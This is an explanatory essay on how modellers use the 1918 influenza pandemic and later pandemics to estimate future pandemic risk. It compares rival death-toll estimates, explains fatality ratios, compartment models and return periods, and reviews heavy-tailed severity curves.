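# Using the 1918 Influenza and Other Past Pandemics to Model Future Pandemic Risk

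## The 1918 pandemic and the ways models use it

The 1918 to 1920 influenza pandemic was the deadliest on record. *1918 Influenza* (Taubenberger and Morens, 2006) estimates that about 500 million people, a third of the world's population, fell ill and about 50 million died. Other estimates of the death toll range from 20 to 100 million. Because severe pandemics are rare and researchers can't stage them as experiments, epidemiologists who model future pandemics rely on this one and the few milder ones since. They use 1918 data on speed of spread, death rates and school closures. These data predate antibiotics, intensive care, rapid tests and effective influenza vaccines, so some may not apply to a future pandemic.

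### What happened from 1918 to 1920

The first well-documented outbreak struck Camp Funston, an army training camp in Kansas, in the spring of 1918. The camp could house more than 40,000 soldiers, and *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018) describes barracks with 150 beds in one open room. Trains and troopships carried the virus to other camps, to civilians and across the Atlantic. This first wave made millions ill but killed relatively few. Newspapers in neutral Spain, which had no wartime censorship, reported the disruption, and *Influenza Pandemic* (Phillips, 2014) traces the misleading name "Spanish flu" to those reports.

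A far deadlier wave began in late August 1918, almost simultaneously in three wartime ports: Freetown in Sierra Leone, Brest in France and Boston in the United States. Ships and railways had spread it around the world by the end of the year. Philadelphia alone lost more than 11,000 people in October. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* (Saunders-Hastings and Krewski, 2016) notes that most of the pandemic's deaths occurred within about four months that autumn. Another wave followed in early 1919. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* adds a fourth in early 1920, which many histories leave out, so sources give different end dates for the pandemic. Researchers still dispute why the waves came so close together and why the autumn wave was so much deadlier.

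Even in the autumn, most patients had ordinary influenza and recovered. Those who died usually died of pneumonia, and in most severe cases bacteria had invaded lungs that the virus had already damaged. Doctors had no antibiotics for the pneumonia and no effective vaccine. Many of them blamed influenza on a bacterium, *Bacillus influenzae*, and researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933. Bed rest and good nursing were the only treatment that helped, but the war had taken many doctors and nurses away from civilian practice. Few health authorities required doctors to report influenza, so the early stages of many local outbreaks went unrecorded.

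### Other pandemics for comparison

The table lists 1918 and the pandemics that modellers most often compare with it. Labels such as H1N1 and H2N2 refer to two proteins that the immune system learns to recognise on the surface of influenza A viruses. The death tolls for 1889, 1957 and 1968 come from Saunders-Hastings and Krewski, the range for 2009 from *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, and the COVID-19 figure from WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026).

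| Pandemic | Pathogen | Rough deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1892 | Disputed: influenza A (H3N8) or a coronavirus | 1 million |
| 1918–1920 | Influenza A (H1N1) | 50 million (estimates from 20 to 100 million) |
| 1957–1958 | Influenza A (H2N2) | 1 to 2 million |
| 1968–1970 | Influenza A (H3N2) | 0.5 to 2 million |
| 2009–2010 | Influenza A (a new H1N1) | 150,000 to 575,000 |
| COVID-19 (deaths for 2020–2023) | Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 | 22 million |

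World population in 1918 was about 1.8 billion, so 50 million deaths were nearly 3 percent of humanity. COVID-19 killed about 0.3 percent of a population of roughly 8 billion, over four years.

These tolls depend heavily on the counting method. For 2009, laboratories confirmed only 18,500 deaths, but the range in the table comes from statistical models. Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths, less than a third of WHO's total, which also includes deaths from disrupted health care.

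The cause of the 1889 pandemic is uncertain too. Several recent studies of its symptoms and spread favour a coronavirus, OC43, which now causes colds. *Candidate historical events for the emergence of Human Coronavirus OC43* (Shaw and Gatherer, 2023) used genetic sequences to estimate that OC43 separated from its relative in cattle between 1898 and 1902, about a decade too late to cause the pandemic, though the margins of error include the 1880s. Antibodies in old blood samples point to H3N8 influenza. Because so few pandemics are on record, counting this one as a coronavirus pandemic instead of an influenza pandemic would noticeably change the estimated frequency of both kinds.

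### The basic measures

*Excess mortality* is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic. England and Wales had 10,180 deaths per million people in 2020, compared with an average of about 9,060 over the previous five years, so the excess was about 1,120 per million. The method is well suited to 1918 because it requires only a count of deaths, without diagnoses. *Excess Deaths and Immunoprotection during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Taiwan* applies it by comparing November and December 1918 with the same months of neighbouring years.

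The *case fatality ratio* is the share of recognised cases that end in death. If doctors recognise 1,000 cases and 10 of those patients die, the ratio is 1 percent. The *infection fatality ratio* is the share of all infections, recognised or not, that end in death. If another 1,000 people had unrecognised infections and all survived, the infection fatality ratio is 0.5 percent.

The *attack rate* is the share of a population that an epidemic infects. Some authors count only people who became ill. By that measure, the attack rate in schools in 1957 was 40 to 60 percent.

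The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. At an R of 1.4, ten infected people pass the virus to fourteen others. R0 is the value of R in a population where nobody is immune, and the effective R is its value under actual conditions. If R0 is 2 and half the population is immune, the effective R is 1 and the epidemic stops growing.

The *generation interval* is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Any estimate of R has to be given with the interval it assumes, because the records directly show only how fast deaths rose. In Boyacá, a region of Colombia, deaths from respiratory illness doubled about every six days in the autumn of 1918. *The 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic in Boyacá, Colombia* derives an R of 1.4 from that growth if the interval was three days, and 1.5 to 1.6 if it was four.

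### How a compartment model works

A compartment model moves people between states at set rates. In the simplest version, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Suppose 100 people in a town of 100,000 are infected and everyone else is susceptible. An infection lasts four days on average, so a quarter of the infected recover each day, and each infected person infects someone every two days. R0 is then 2. On the first day about 50 people catch the virus and 25 recover, which leaves 125 infected. The model repeats this calculation for each day that follows.

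As the epidemic grows, more of the people an infected person meets have already had the virus. Once only half the town is susceptible, each infected person infects one other on average, and the number of infected people stops rising. New infections continue while the epidemic declines, and by the end about 80 percent of the town has caught the virus. With an R0 of 1.5, the final figure would be about 58 percent.

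Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than this. The simple model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that people do not reduce their contacts as deaths rise. Modellers therefore add compartments for age groups, hospital patients or vaccinated people, and let contact rates change over time. Each addition requires another number, which modellers of severe pandemics often take from 1918.

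### From infections to deaths

A simple identity connects the spread of a virus to its death toll:

**deaths = population × attack rate × infection fatality ratio**

Closures lower the attack rate, antibiotics lower the infection fatality ratio, and vaccines can lower both.

The identity also shows that a death toll alone does not determine how deadly each infection was. If 50 million of 1.8 billion people died, and the virus infected only the third of the population that fell ill, it killed about 8 percent of those it infected. If it infected half the population, the figure is about 5.6 percent. Humphreys holds that it infected nearly everyone alive, which would put the ratio just under 3 percent. A modeller who took the 8 percent from one source and near-universal infection from another would get about 150 million deaths for 1918, three times the toll from which the 8 percent was calculated.

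The attack rate and the infection fatality ratio both depend on the population as well as the virus. By Phillips's figures, influenza killed 23.6 percent of the people of Western Samoa. In American Samoa, some 40 miles away, the governor had imposed a strict quarantine, so the attack rate for the same virus was zero and nobody died.

The share of infected people who died also varied. *Scientific Insights into the 1918 Influenza Pandemic and Their Implications* (Taubenberger, 2019) puts the case fatality ratio at about 1 percent in the United States and much higher in many poorer countries and in crowded military camps. *Severe mortality impact of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Chile* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) found a roughly tenfold difference in excess mortality between Chilean provinces during the 1957 pandemic. Provinces with high death rates in ordinary years tended to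 have higher excess mortality, and differences in those ordinary death rates accounted for about 40 percent of the variation.

R depends on the population too. It is the product of the chance of infection per contact, the number of contacts per day and the number of days a person stays infectious. Even if biology fixed the chance of infection and the infectious period, R would change with crowding, season and social habits. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* finds only limited evidence that a value calculated in one region applies in another. Applying a 1918 value to the present, a step called *transfer*, is an even larger extrapolation.

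### Three uses of the historical record

Some researchers treat 1918 as one entry in a series of past pandemics, which they use to estimate how often pandemics occur and how severe they are. Taubenberger counts 14 influenza pandemics in the 510 years since 1510, or one every 36 years on average, but the gaps are irregular. According to the US Office of the Public Health Service Historian, epidemiologists in the 1960s and early 1970s believed that pandemics followed an eleven-year cycle, but they gave up the idea when 1979 passed without one.

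Severity is harder to average than frequency because one event dominates. Saunders-Hastings and Krewski cite annual excess death rates of 598 per 100,000 people for the 1918 pandemic, 40.6 for 1957 and 16.9 for 1968. They warn that the three figures were produced by different methods. Even so, 1918 accounts for about nine tenths of the sum, so any average severity mostly reflects that one pandemic.

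Other modellers use the 1918 pandemic to estimate parameters, the numbers a model of spread needs before it can run. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* reports that Mills and colleagues used deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 45 US cities to estimate an R0 between 2 and 3, while Ferguson and colleagues estimated about 2. A modeller can put such a value into a compartment model of a present-day country. The result depends on whether the original measurement was sound and whether applying it to the present day is justified, not on how often pandemics like that of 1918 occur.

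Governments also use 1918 as a planning scenario. Chandra and Christensen observe in *Preparing for Pandemic Influenza* that health authorities in many countries treat it as a model of future pandemics. Fear of a repeat has guided a good deal of public and private spending. A planner who asks whether hospitals could cope with another 1918 needs a coherent description of the event but not its probability. It is a mistake, however, to multiply the 1918 death rate by today's population and present the result as a forecast without also estimating the probability of such a pandemic and justifying the use of the 1918 rate today.

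### Two questions about a modern 1918

"Another 1918" may mean the return of the 1918 virus itself. People would have some immunity to it, because its descendants have circulated ever since and the pandemic viruses of 1957, 1968 and 2009 all carried genes descended from it. The direct H1N1 line disappeared from people in 1957 but returned in 1977. Taubenberger and Morens add that existing antiviral drugs would probably work against the 1918 virus. Both the attack rate and the infection fatality ratio should therefore be lower than in 1918.

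Most modellers consider a different virus, as dangerous as the 1918 virus and as new to the human immune system as that virus was then. Immunity to the 1918 family of viruses would help little against it. Taubenberger and Morens judged, without offering a calculation, that such a virus would probably kill more than 100 million people even with modern drugs and vaccines. In 2006, when the world had about 6.5 billion people, 100 million deaths would have been about 1.5 percent of the population, roughly half the share that died in 1918.

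A virus "as dangerous" as the 1918 one could mean a virus with the same biological effects or one that kills the same share of the people it infects. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1918 virus killed 2 percent of the people it infected, and that modern hospitals would have saved half of those who died. A virus with the same biological effects would then kill 1 percent today in a country with such hospitals. A modeller who enters 2 percent for that country has assumed a virus about twice as dangerous as the one of 1918.

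## How many people died in 1918, and how deadly an infection was

Estimates of the 1918 pandemic's death toll range from 17 million to 100 million, mainly because most people lived where officials registered deaths poorly or not at all. The figure modellers use determines how severe they consider the worst influenza pandemic on record, and therefore the return period they calculate for it. It also affects their estimate of how deadly each infection was.

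### Counting deaths without reliable diagnoses

Researchers can count the deaths that doctors attributed to influenza and pneumonia, or estimate excess deaths from all causes. The two methods give similar answers where doctors certified most deaths. *The Pandemic of Influenza in 1918-1919* (Dauer, 1957) reports that influenza and pneumonia made up 92 percent of the all-cause excess in the United States.

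*Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) found hardly any increase in recorded respiratory deaths in British India in 1918. The increase was recorded under "fevers", a heading that also covered malaria, so a count of respiratory deaths alone would miss nearly the whole epidemic there.

All-cause counts avoid this problem, but they also include deaths from war, famine and other diseases. *Patterns of mortality during pandemic* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2020) charts Italian death rates by age for women only, because war losses distorted the rates for men.

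The estimate of excess deaths also depends on which years count as normal. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented country whose death rate per 100,000 people is 3,700 in 1916, 3,500 in 1917, 5,800 in 1918, 4,500 in 1920 and 4,400 in 1921. The excess in 1918 is 2,300 per 100,000 compared with 1917, the normal year with the lowest rate, and 1,300 compared with 1920, the normal year with the highest. Compared with the average of the four normal years, 4,025, the excess is 1,775. If the country has 10 million people, these comparisons give 230,000, 130,000 and 177,500 pandemic deaths.

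There is reason to use the lowest year as the baseline if ordinary years differ mostly because of seasonal influenza, since that year presumably had the least of it, and to use the year closest to 1918 if war, famine or other diseases were raising death rates around that time. In British Malaya the death rate reached 5,380 per 100,000 in 1918, against little more than 2,000 in most years, but malaria had pushed it to 6,510 in 1911. A baseline that included 1911 would therefore understate the number of deaths caused by the pandemic.

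Monthly records help keep other epidemics out of the count. Cholera killed 2,693 people in Taiwan in 1919 and 1,675 in 1920. Murray and colleagues compared the whole of 1918 to 1920 with the three years on either side, so their estimate of excess deaths, 1.44 percent of the population, included the cholera deaths. *Excess Deaths and Immunoprotection during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Taiwan* used only the pandemic months and found 1.38 percent. The difference is small here, but it would be greater where the other epidemic was larger.

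For places without a usable death register, researchers apply a death rate from a population that had one, and they still do this for recent pandemics. According to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost half the world's countries lacked the data to track excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and those countries may differ systematically from the rest.

### The rival totals

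Edwin Jordan's estimate from the 1920s, about 21.5 million deaths, stood for decades. In 1991 Patterson and Pyle raised it to between 24.7 and 39.3 million and preferred about 30 million. Some models of pandemic risk use 32 million, the midpoint of that range.

The figure of 50 million comes from Johnson and Mueller (2002), *Updating the Accounts*. They gathered national estimates from published work and from a 1998 conference on the pandemic, and asked researchers around the world to comment on them. Some of these estimates cover only the autumn wave, some only certified influenza deaths, and some only part of a country. Since nearly every re-examination of a country had raised its toll, Johnson and Mueller judged that 50 million might be only half the true number. The figure of 100 million comes from that judgement and was not calculated from deaths in any set of countries.

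In their tables, the continental totals add up to between 32.3 and 42.3 million deaths, but the printed world total is above 48.8 million, and no line accounts for the difference. Some of the printed death rates are also wrong. India's is given as 6.1 per 1,000 people, but 18.5 million deaths among 305.7 million people is about 61 per 1,000. A modeller who used the printed rate instead of the count would understate India's deaths by a factor of ten.

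Spreeuwenberg and colleagues used a uniform method instead. They took all-cause deaths by age for thirteen countries, mostly in western Europe, and added British India, which together held about a fifth of the world's population. They used a regression model to remove the long-term trend in mortality and, in countries where the war had visibly raised death rates in 1918, the effect of the war. They then averaged the countries' excess death rates and applied the average to the whole world. This gave 14.9 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, a total of 17.4 million. Without India, the total falls to 11.2 million.

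### India, China and the case against each total

India and China held more than two fifths of the world's population, and neither has a reliable count of deaths. For India, Johnson and Mueller used 18.5 million. Chandra, Kuljanin and Wray (2012), in *Mortality From the Influenza Pandemic of 1918–1919*, worked from census populations instead of death registers and found at most 13.88 million deaths in the districts they studied. The assumptions of an influential 1951 study would have given 17.21 million for the same districts. *Death and the Modern Empire* (2019) cites recent support for 11 to 14 million.

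Johnson and Mueller's table gives a range of 4 to 9.5 million deaths for China, which reflects conflicting accounts rather than a margin of error around a measurement. One historian, who found little evidence of the pandemic in China, had argued that it largely spared the country. Johnson and Mueller replied that a lack of records is not evidence that people stayed well. China had 472 million people, so each additional death per 1,000 adds almost half a million to the world total.

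Spreeuwenberg and colleagues tested the higher death tolls by adding them to the world's death rate in 1922, an ordinary year. With 50 million extra deaths, the world's average excess mortality would match India's. With 100 million, India would fall below the world average, although historians usually describe it as the hardest-hit country. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues consider any total above 25 million unlikely.

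They also doubt that influenza caused all of India's excess deaths. Elsewhere, death rates rose most in relative terms among young adults, but in India they rose most among children under 15. Indian death rates were also above the baseline in every month of 1918 and 1919. Over the first eight months of 1918, before the worst wave, the excess averaged 77 deaths per 100,000 people a month. If other causes produced that excess and continued at the same rate, they would account for about 2.2 million excess deaths in British India over the year. Influenza may still have caused some of the early deaths, since Dauer notes outbreaks in India in June and July.

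The low total has weaknesses too. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues regard underestimation as very unlikely because they used deaths from all causes, but this holds only if officials registered nearly every death. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, challenged that assumption for Japan, where estimates from death records range from 257,000 to 481,000. Chandra used population counts by prefecture and estimated a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6 to 3.7 percent. This loss may overstate the deaths, because a population can also shrink when fewer babies are born or people leave. Even so, a fourfold gap in a country with a working registration system is a reason for caution about totals based on death registers.

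The estimate of 17.4 million deaths worldwide also depends on how the country rates were averaged. India had 60 percent of the people in the Spreeuwenberg sample and about a sixth of the world's population, but supplied only one of the fourteen rates. If India lost 11 to 14 million people, that estimate leaves only 3.4 to 6.4 million deaths for the rest of the world. Johnson and Mueller list 7.7 million for Europe, Africa, the Americas and Indonesia alone. The 17.4 million total can be right only if many of the Indian deaths had other causes, as Spreeuwenberg and colleagues suspect, or if the other counts are too high.

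If we replace Johnson and Mueller's figure of 18.5 million deaths in India with 11 to 14 million, their continental totals add up to about 25 to 38 million. That range still depends on weak figures for China and Africa, but a modeller can explain where it comes from. A central estimate near 30 million, with a low case of 17 million and a high case of 50 million, is easier to defend than any single published total.

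### Three figures that do not fit together

Taubenberger and Morens open their article with three numbers that other writers often repeat: about 500 million people ill, about 50 million dead, and a case fatality ratio above 2.5 percent. The first two numbers give a ratio of 10 percent, which is consistent with "above 2.5 percent" but contradicts "about 2.5 percent" when someone repeats the ratio that way. At 2.5 percent, 500 million cases would mean 12.5 million deaths, and 50 million deaths would require 2 billion cases, more than the world's population in 1918.

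The three numbers describe different populations. The estimate of 500 million infections comes from applying the 28 percent illness rate found in American household surveys to a world population of 1.8 billion. The 50 million deaths are Johnson and Mueller's world total, more than half of it from Asia. A fatality ratio of 2 to 3 percent fits records from richer countries. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, compared the new coronavirus with a 2 percent death rate for 1918. He later explained to ABC10, an American television station, that he meant the rate in the United States and Britain only.

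The table shows the share of infected people who died under each combination of death toll and number of infections.

| Deaths worldwide | 500 million infected (28%) | 900 million infected (50%) | 1.8 billion infected (everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 million | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 32 million | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 50 million | 10% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 million | 20% | 11% | 5.6% |

If 2.5 percent of infected people died worldwide, the virus must have infected about 39 percent of humanity to kill 17.4 million people, and 71 percent to kill 32 million. A toll of 50 million is impossible at that ratio because it would require more infections than there were people. In India, 11 to 14 million deaths amount to between 3.6 and 4.6 percent of the whole population, so the ratio there must have been higher than 2.5 percent even if the virus infected everyone, unless other causes account for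 a large part of the toll.

### What household surveys measured

Nobody can calculate a true infection fatality ratio for 1918, because doctors had no test to show who was infected. Published reports did not define a case, and *The Relationship between Tuberculosis and Influenza Death during the Influenza (H1N1) Pandemic* concludes that they probably recorded what doctors now call influenza-like illness. Researchers could not look for antibodies to the virus until the 1930s, by which time its descendants had been infecting people for more than a decade.

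The two main errors in estimating the case fatality ratio have opposite effects. Unrecognised infections make it higher than the infection fatality ratio, while other illnesses mistaken for influenza make it too low. If a survey finds that 15 of 1,000 people who were ill died, the ratio is 1.5 percent. But if 200 of the 1,000 had some other illness and survived, the ratio among true influenza patients is 1.9 percent. Missed mild infections also make the very high fatality among reported human cases of H5N1 bird flu harder to interpret.

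Household surveys counted patients whom no doctor saw. *Statistics of Influenza Morbidity* (Frost, 1920) describes the largest set, which the US Public Health Service carried out in ten cities and in smaller Maryland communities. Inspectors went from house to house in ten or more districts of each place and aimed to cover at least 5,000 people per city. They asked who had been ill since 1 September 1918 with influenza, pneumonia or something that might have been influenza, and who had died. The share who had been ill ranged from 15 percent in Louisville, where the survey ended before the epidemic did, to 53.5 percent in San Antonio.

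Dauer notes that death rates in the surveyed areas rose and fell with the number of pneumonia cases, not influenza cases, so a modeller can't infer how many people were infected in a city from how many died. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* reports case fatality ratios from seven of the surveyed areas, ranging from 0.9 to 2.1 percent among white residents and from 0.8 to 3.4 percent among Black residents. These ratios are not adjusted for age because there were too few deaths.

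*1918 pandemic morbidity* (Mamelund, 2018) reports a survey in Bergen, Norway, that covered all three waves, from July 1918 to March 1919. Of the 10,633 people surveyed, 4,818 had been ill and 72 had died. The case fatality ratio was 1.5 percent, with a range of about 1.2 to 1.9 percent allowing for chance. The summer wave accounted for 57 percent of the illnesses, so a survey that asked only about illness from September onwards, as the American ones did, would have missed most of the cases.

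Dividing national deaths by national cases gives similar values for the United States. If 28 percent of its 103 million people fell ill, there were about 29 million cases. Johnson and Mueller's 675,000 deaths would then give a case fatality ratio of 2.3 percent, and Dauer's estimate of 850,000 would give 2.9 percent. Dauer paired the 850,000 with only 20 million cases, which gives more than 4 percent. The survey ratios are more reliable because the deaths and illnesses come from the same households. For a richer country in 1918, a defensible estimate is that 1 to 3 percent of people who fell ill died, with the infection fatality ratio probably somewhat lower. No comparable data exist for India, China or most of Africa, so modellers of those places are better off using deaths per head of population, which do not depend on a guess about infections.

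### Differences between places

*The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* reports that death rates varied about 40-fold between countries in estimates based on annual deaths from all causes. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923* lists excess mortality of 0.2 percent of the population in Denmark and 4.39 percent in India, a 22-fold difference. The difference reaches 39-fold only when Denmark is compared with a single Indian province, the Central Provinces and Berar, where excess mortality was 7.8 percent. NEJM Clinician reports that Murray and colleagues found average excess mortality of 1.06 percent across 27 countries and linked the differences to income.

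Some of the variation comes from the methods. For Burma, then a province of British India, that list gives an excess of 2.1 percent, while Spreeuwenberg and colleagues use 0.6 percent, from a 1919 report. The highest national rate in Johnson and Mueller's table, 445 deaths per 1,000 people in Cameroon, is the number of deaths divided by the population counted in 1921, after the pandemic had reduced it.

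Spreeuwenberg and colleagues take the wide range as evidence that the counts include deaths from other causes. They point out that countries differed much less in 2009, and that most Dutch provinces had similar death rates in 1918. But large gaps also appear in studies that are less open to this objection. *The 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic in Boyacá, Colombia* compares excess deaths from respiratory illness in places with weekly or monthly records. In Peru, the rate was 29 per 10,000 people in Lima and 288 in Iquitos. The tenfold range between Chilean provinces in 1957 also shows that influenza can affect some parts of a country much more than others.

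National averages can hide large differences between groups. By Johnson and Mueller's figures, New Zealand lost about 7.4 people per 1,000 overall, but the rate was 5.8 among New Zealanders of European descent and 42.4 among the Māori. A modeller who applied the national rate to a population with a different make-up could be wrong several-fold.

A fatality ratio averaged over time has the same drawback. In London, according to the *Report of the County Medical Officer of Health*, the autumn wave caused about twice as many cases as the summer wave but more than ten times as many deaths, so each case was about five times as likely to be fatal. A single ratio for both waves would be nearly four times too high for the summer and about a quarter too low for the autumn, when hospitals were under the most strain.

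## From past pandemics to an annual probability

The annual risk of a severe pandemic depends on how often pandemics begin and what share of them reach a given severity. Suppose three influenza pandemics begin per century and one in ten is at least as severe as the 1918 pandemic. The *exceedance probability*, the chance that an event at least that severe occurs in a given period, is then 0.3 percent a year. The *return period* is one divided by that annual probability, or about 333 years.

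A return period is the average time between events, and the actual gaps vary. An event with a return period of 100 years has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century and a 26 percent chance of happening twice or more.

### How little a few pandemics say about the rate

The simplest model of timing is a Poisson process, in which pandemics begin independently of one another at a rate that does not change over time, an assumption called *stationarity*. Taubenberger's count of 14 influenza pandemics in 510 years gives a 2.7 percent chance of a new pandemic each year, or 24 percent per decade. The model allows for irregular gaps between pandemics. At this rate, about 6 percent of centuries would have none.

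Fourteen events give only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from one pandemic every 67 years to one every 22 years, assuming the count is right. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, cite historians who identify 12 to 17 influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2000, but found usable death tolls for only seven. Seven pandemics in 300 years is a rate of one every 43 years, while 17 is a rate of one every 18 years. The seven include a pandemic in 1898–1900 but not the one that began in 1889.

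The record is even thinner for severe pandemics. Six of the seven pandemics killed between 3 and 8 of every 10,000 people alive at the time, while the 1918 pandemic killed 110 to 270 per 10,000, according to the same table. One such event in 300 years is compatible with a return period anywhere from 54 to about 12,000 years. No statistical method can narrow that range using influenza pandemics alone, so researchers either add other diseases to the sample or simulate pandemics that never happened.

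### A severity curve from 395 epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) pooled epidemics of all infectious diseases. Their list has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have death tolls. Another 108 are recorded only as having killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the remaining 105 have dates but no toll. Marani and colleagues counted outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time as one epidemic, even if the outbreaks occurred on different continents.

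"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" (Marani et al., 2021) measures severity by *epidemic intensity*, an epidemic's deaths per year divided by world population. For 1918, it uses 32 million deaths and obtains 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, which corresponds to a population of about 1.87 billion and a duration of three years.

In 244 of the 395 epidemics, or 62 percent, the intensity was no more than 0.001 per thousand per year, which today would mean about 8,000 deaths a year. This group includes the 105 epidemics without a toll, which Marani and colleagues presumed to be small. To the other 151 they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a threshold. The share of all epidemics with an intensity above *i* is then:

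**H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)**

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the threshold, 0.0113 is the scale parameter, and 1.40 is the shape parameter, which determines how slowly the curve falls. At high intensities, the share of epidemics that exceed a given intensity falls by only 39 percent when that intensity doubles.

For an intensity of 5.7, the expression in square brackets is about 707. Raising it to the power of −1/1.40 gives 0.0092, and multiplying by 0.38 gives 0.0035. About 0.35 percent of epidemics therefore reach the intensity of 1918. That is 1.4 of the 395 epidemics, so the curve at this intensity is based on one or two events.

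The last step is to count epidemics per year. The number varied ninefold over the period and reached 12 in a single year, so Marani and colleagues did not assume a constant rate. If *n* epidemics begin in a year, the chance that all of them stay below intensity *i* is (1 − H)^n. They averaged this chance over the years in each 20-year window and subtracted the result from one to get the annual probability of at least one epidemic reaching *i*. For rare events, this probability is almost equal to H times the average number of epidemics per year.

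Marani and colleagues report a return period of 400 years for 2000 to 2019, which implies about 0.7 epidemics a year (0.7 × 0.35 percent per epidemic is roughly 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400). They report 91 years for the period around 1918, which implies about three epidemics a year. Both calculations use the same severity curve, so the apparent fourfold fall in risk comes entirely from the drop in the number of epidemics per year. If the rate were constant, 395 epidemics in 346 years would give a return period of about 250 years, close to the 235 they obtained from a conventional stationary model.

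### What the assumed toll does to the answer

The figure of 32 million deaths is one estimate among many. Other things equal, a toll of 17 million would shorten the return period from 400 to roughly 250 years, because less intense epidemics are more common. A toll of 50 million would lengthen it to about 550 years, and a toll of 100 million to about 900 years.

Marani and colleagues give a much narrower 95 percent confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. They obtained it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50 percent and refitting the curve. This tests how errors in the records affect the curve, but they looked up the same intensity, 5.7, on every refitted curve.

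The intensity of the 1918 pandemic on this scale depends as much on the duration assigned to it as on its death toll. Most of the deaths occurred within about four months, but the calculation spreads them over three years. If all 32 million deaths were counted in one year, the intensity would be about 17 and the return period almost 900 years. That is not a corrected estimate, because measuring other epidemics the same way would raise their intensities too and change the curve.

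The same holds for COVID-19. Marani and colleagues used 3.5 million reported deaths over 72 weeks, an intensity of 0.33, and found a return period of 59 years. WHO's later estimate of 22 million deaths over four years gives an intensity of about 0.7 and a return period of roughly 90 years. Marani and colleagues also calculated a return period of 209 years for a scenario in which COVID-19, without closures and quarantine, killed eight times as many people.

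### The premises behind the curve

Marani and colleagues apply one severity curve to every disease and every era. They justify this by its fit to intensities across almost four orders of magnitude, but a good fit to a mixture of diseases does not show that each disease follows the same curve. European plague epidemics of the 17th and 18th centuries helped determine the curve's shape, and plague has far fewer opportunities to spread in a modern city than a respiratory virus does. If respiratory viruses are more likely than other pathogens to spread worldwide, the 0.35 percent estimate is too low for them.

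Early records are also incomplete, and chroniclers were more likely to write about a catastrophe than a small outbreak. If they missed one small epidemic for every epidemic on the list, the true total would be 790, the share reaching the intensity of 1918 would be half as large, and the return period today would be about 800 years. Marani and colleagues reply that poor monitoring mainly affects the early part of the record and leaves recent estimates intact. That is a fair defence of the count for 2000 to 2019, but not of the severity curve, which comes wholly from epidemics before 1946.

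The curve excludes epidemics that were ended by vaccines or effective treatment, all epidemics after 1945, and those still under way, such as HIV/AIDS. It therefore describes a world without modern vaccines and drugs, and the 400-year return period is for an epidemic that would reach the intensity of 1918 in such a world. An epidemic that actually reached that intensity today should be rarer, but the curve can't be used to estimate how much rarer.

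Pooling gives a much firmer estimate than one influenza pandemic could, but it assumes that plague, smallpox and influenza all come from the same probability distribution. The result is best read as a rough figure of a few hundred years, not as 400 years give or take 80.

### Heavy tails

In a distribution with a *heavy tail*, the chance of very large events falls slowly as size grows. Fan and colleagues show how much this matters by calibrating two curves to results from a commercial model of US influenza deaths by AIR Worldwide, a company that models catastrophes for insurers. The hyperbolic curve has a heavy tail, while the exponential curve has one they describe as neither heavy nor thin. For a pandemic like that of 1918, the return periods are similar, at 150 years on the exponential curve and 175 on the hyperbolic. For a pandemic about three and a half times as deadly, they are 27 million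 years on the exponential curve and 875 on the hyperbolic. AIR's own estimate for the deadlier pandemic was 1,000 years.

Two curves can give similar return periods for a pandemic like that of 1918 but very different ones for a worse pandemic. The curves also differ for milder pandemics. For one that kills 4 of every 10,000 Americans, the exponential gives a return period of 10 years, which Fan and colleagues consider unrealistic, and the hyperbolic gives 63 years.

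Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that the distribution of epidemic death tolls has such a heavy tail that the data behave as if the average were infinite. They collected 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for almost two fifths of the deaths in the dataset. If the underlying average were finite, the largest event's share of the total should shrink towards zero as more events accumulate, but in their data it does not.

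They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The shape parameter was 1.62, somewhat higher than the 1.40 of Marani and colleagues. Far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding a given toll falls by only about 35 percent each time the toll doubles, so each larger size class adds more to the average toll than the one below it. Without an upper limit on deaths, the average is infinite, as it is for any shape parameter of 1 or more.

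Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains how such a tail could arise from ordinary growth rates. Deaths in an epidemic multiply, so modest differences in growth rates lead to large differences in the final toll. If an epidemic of any size has a 65 percent chance of doubling again, the distribution of tolls will have this kind of tail.

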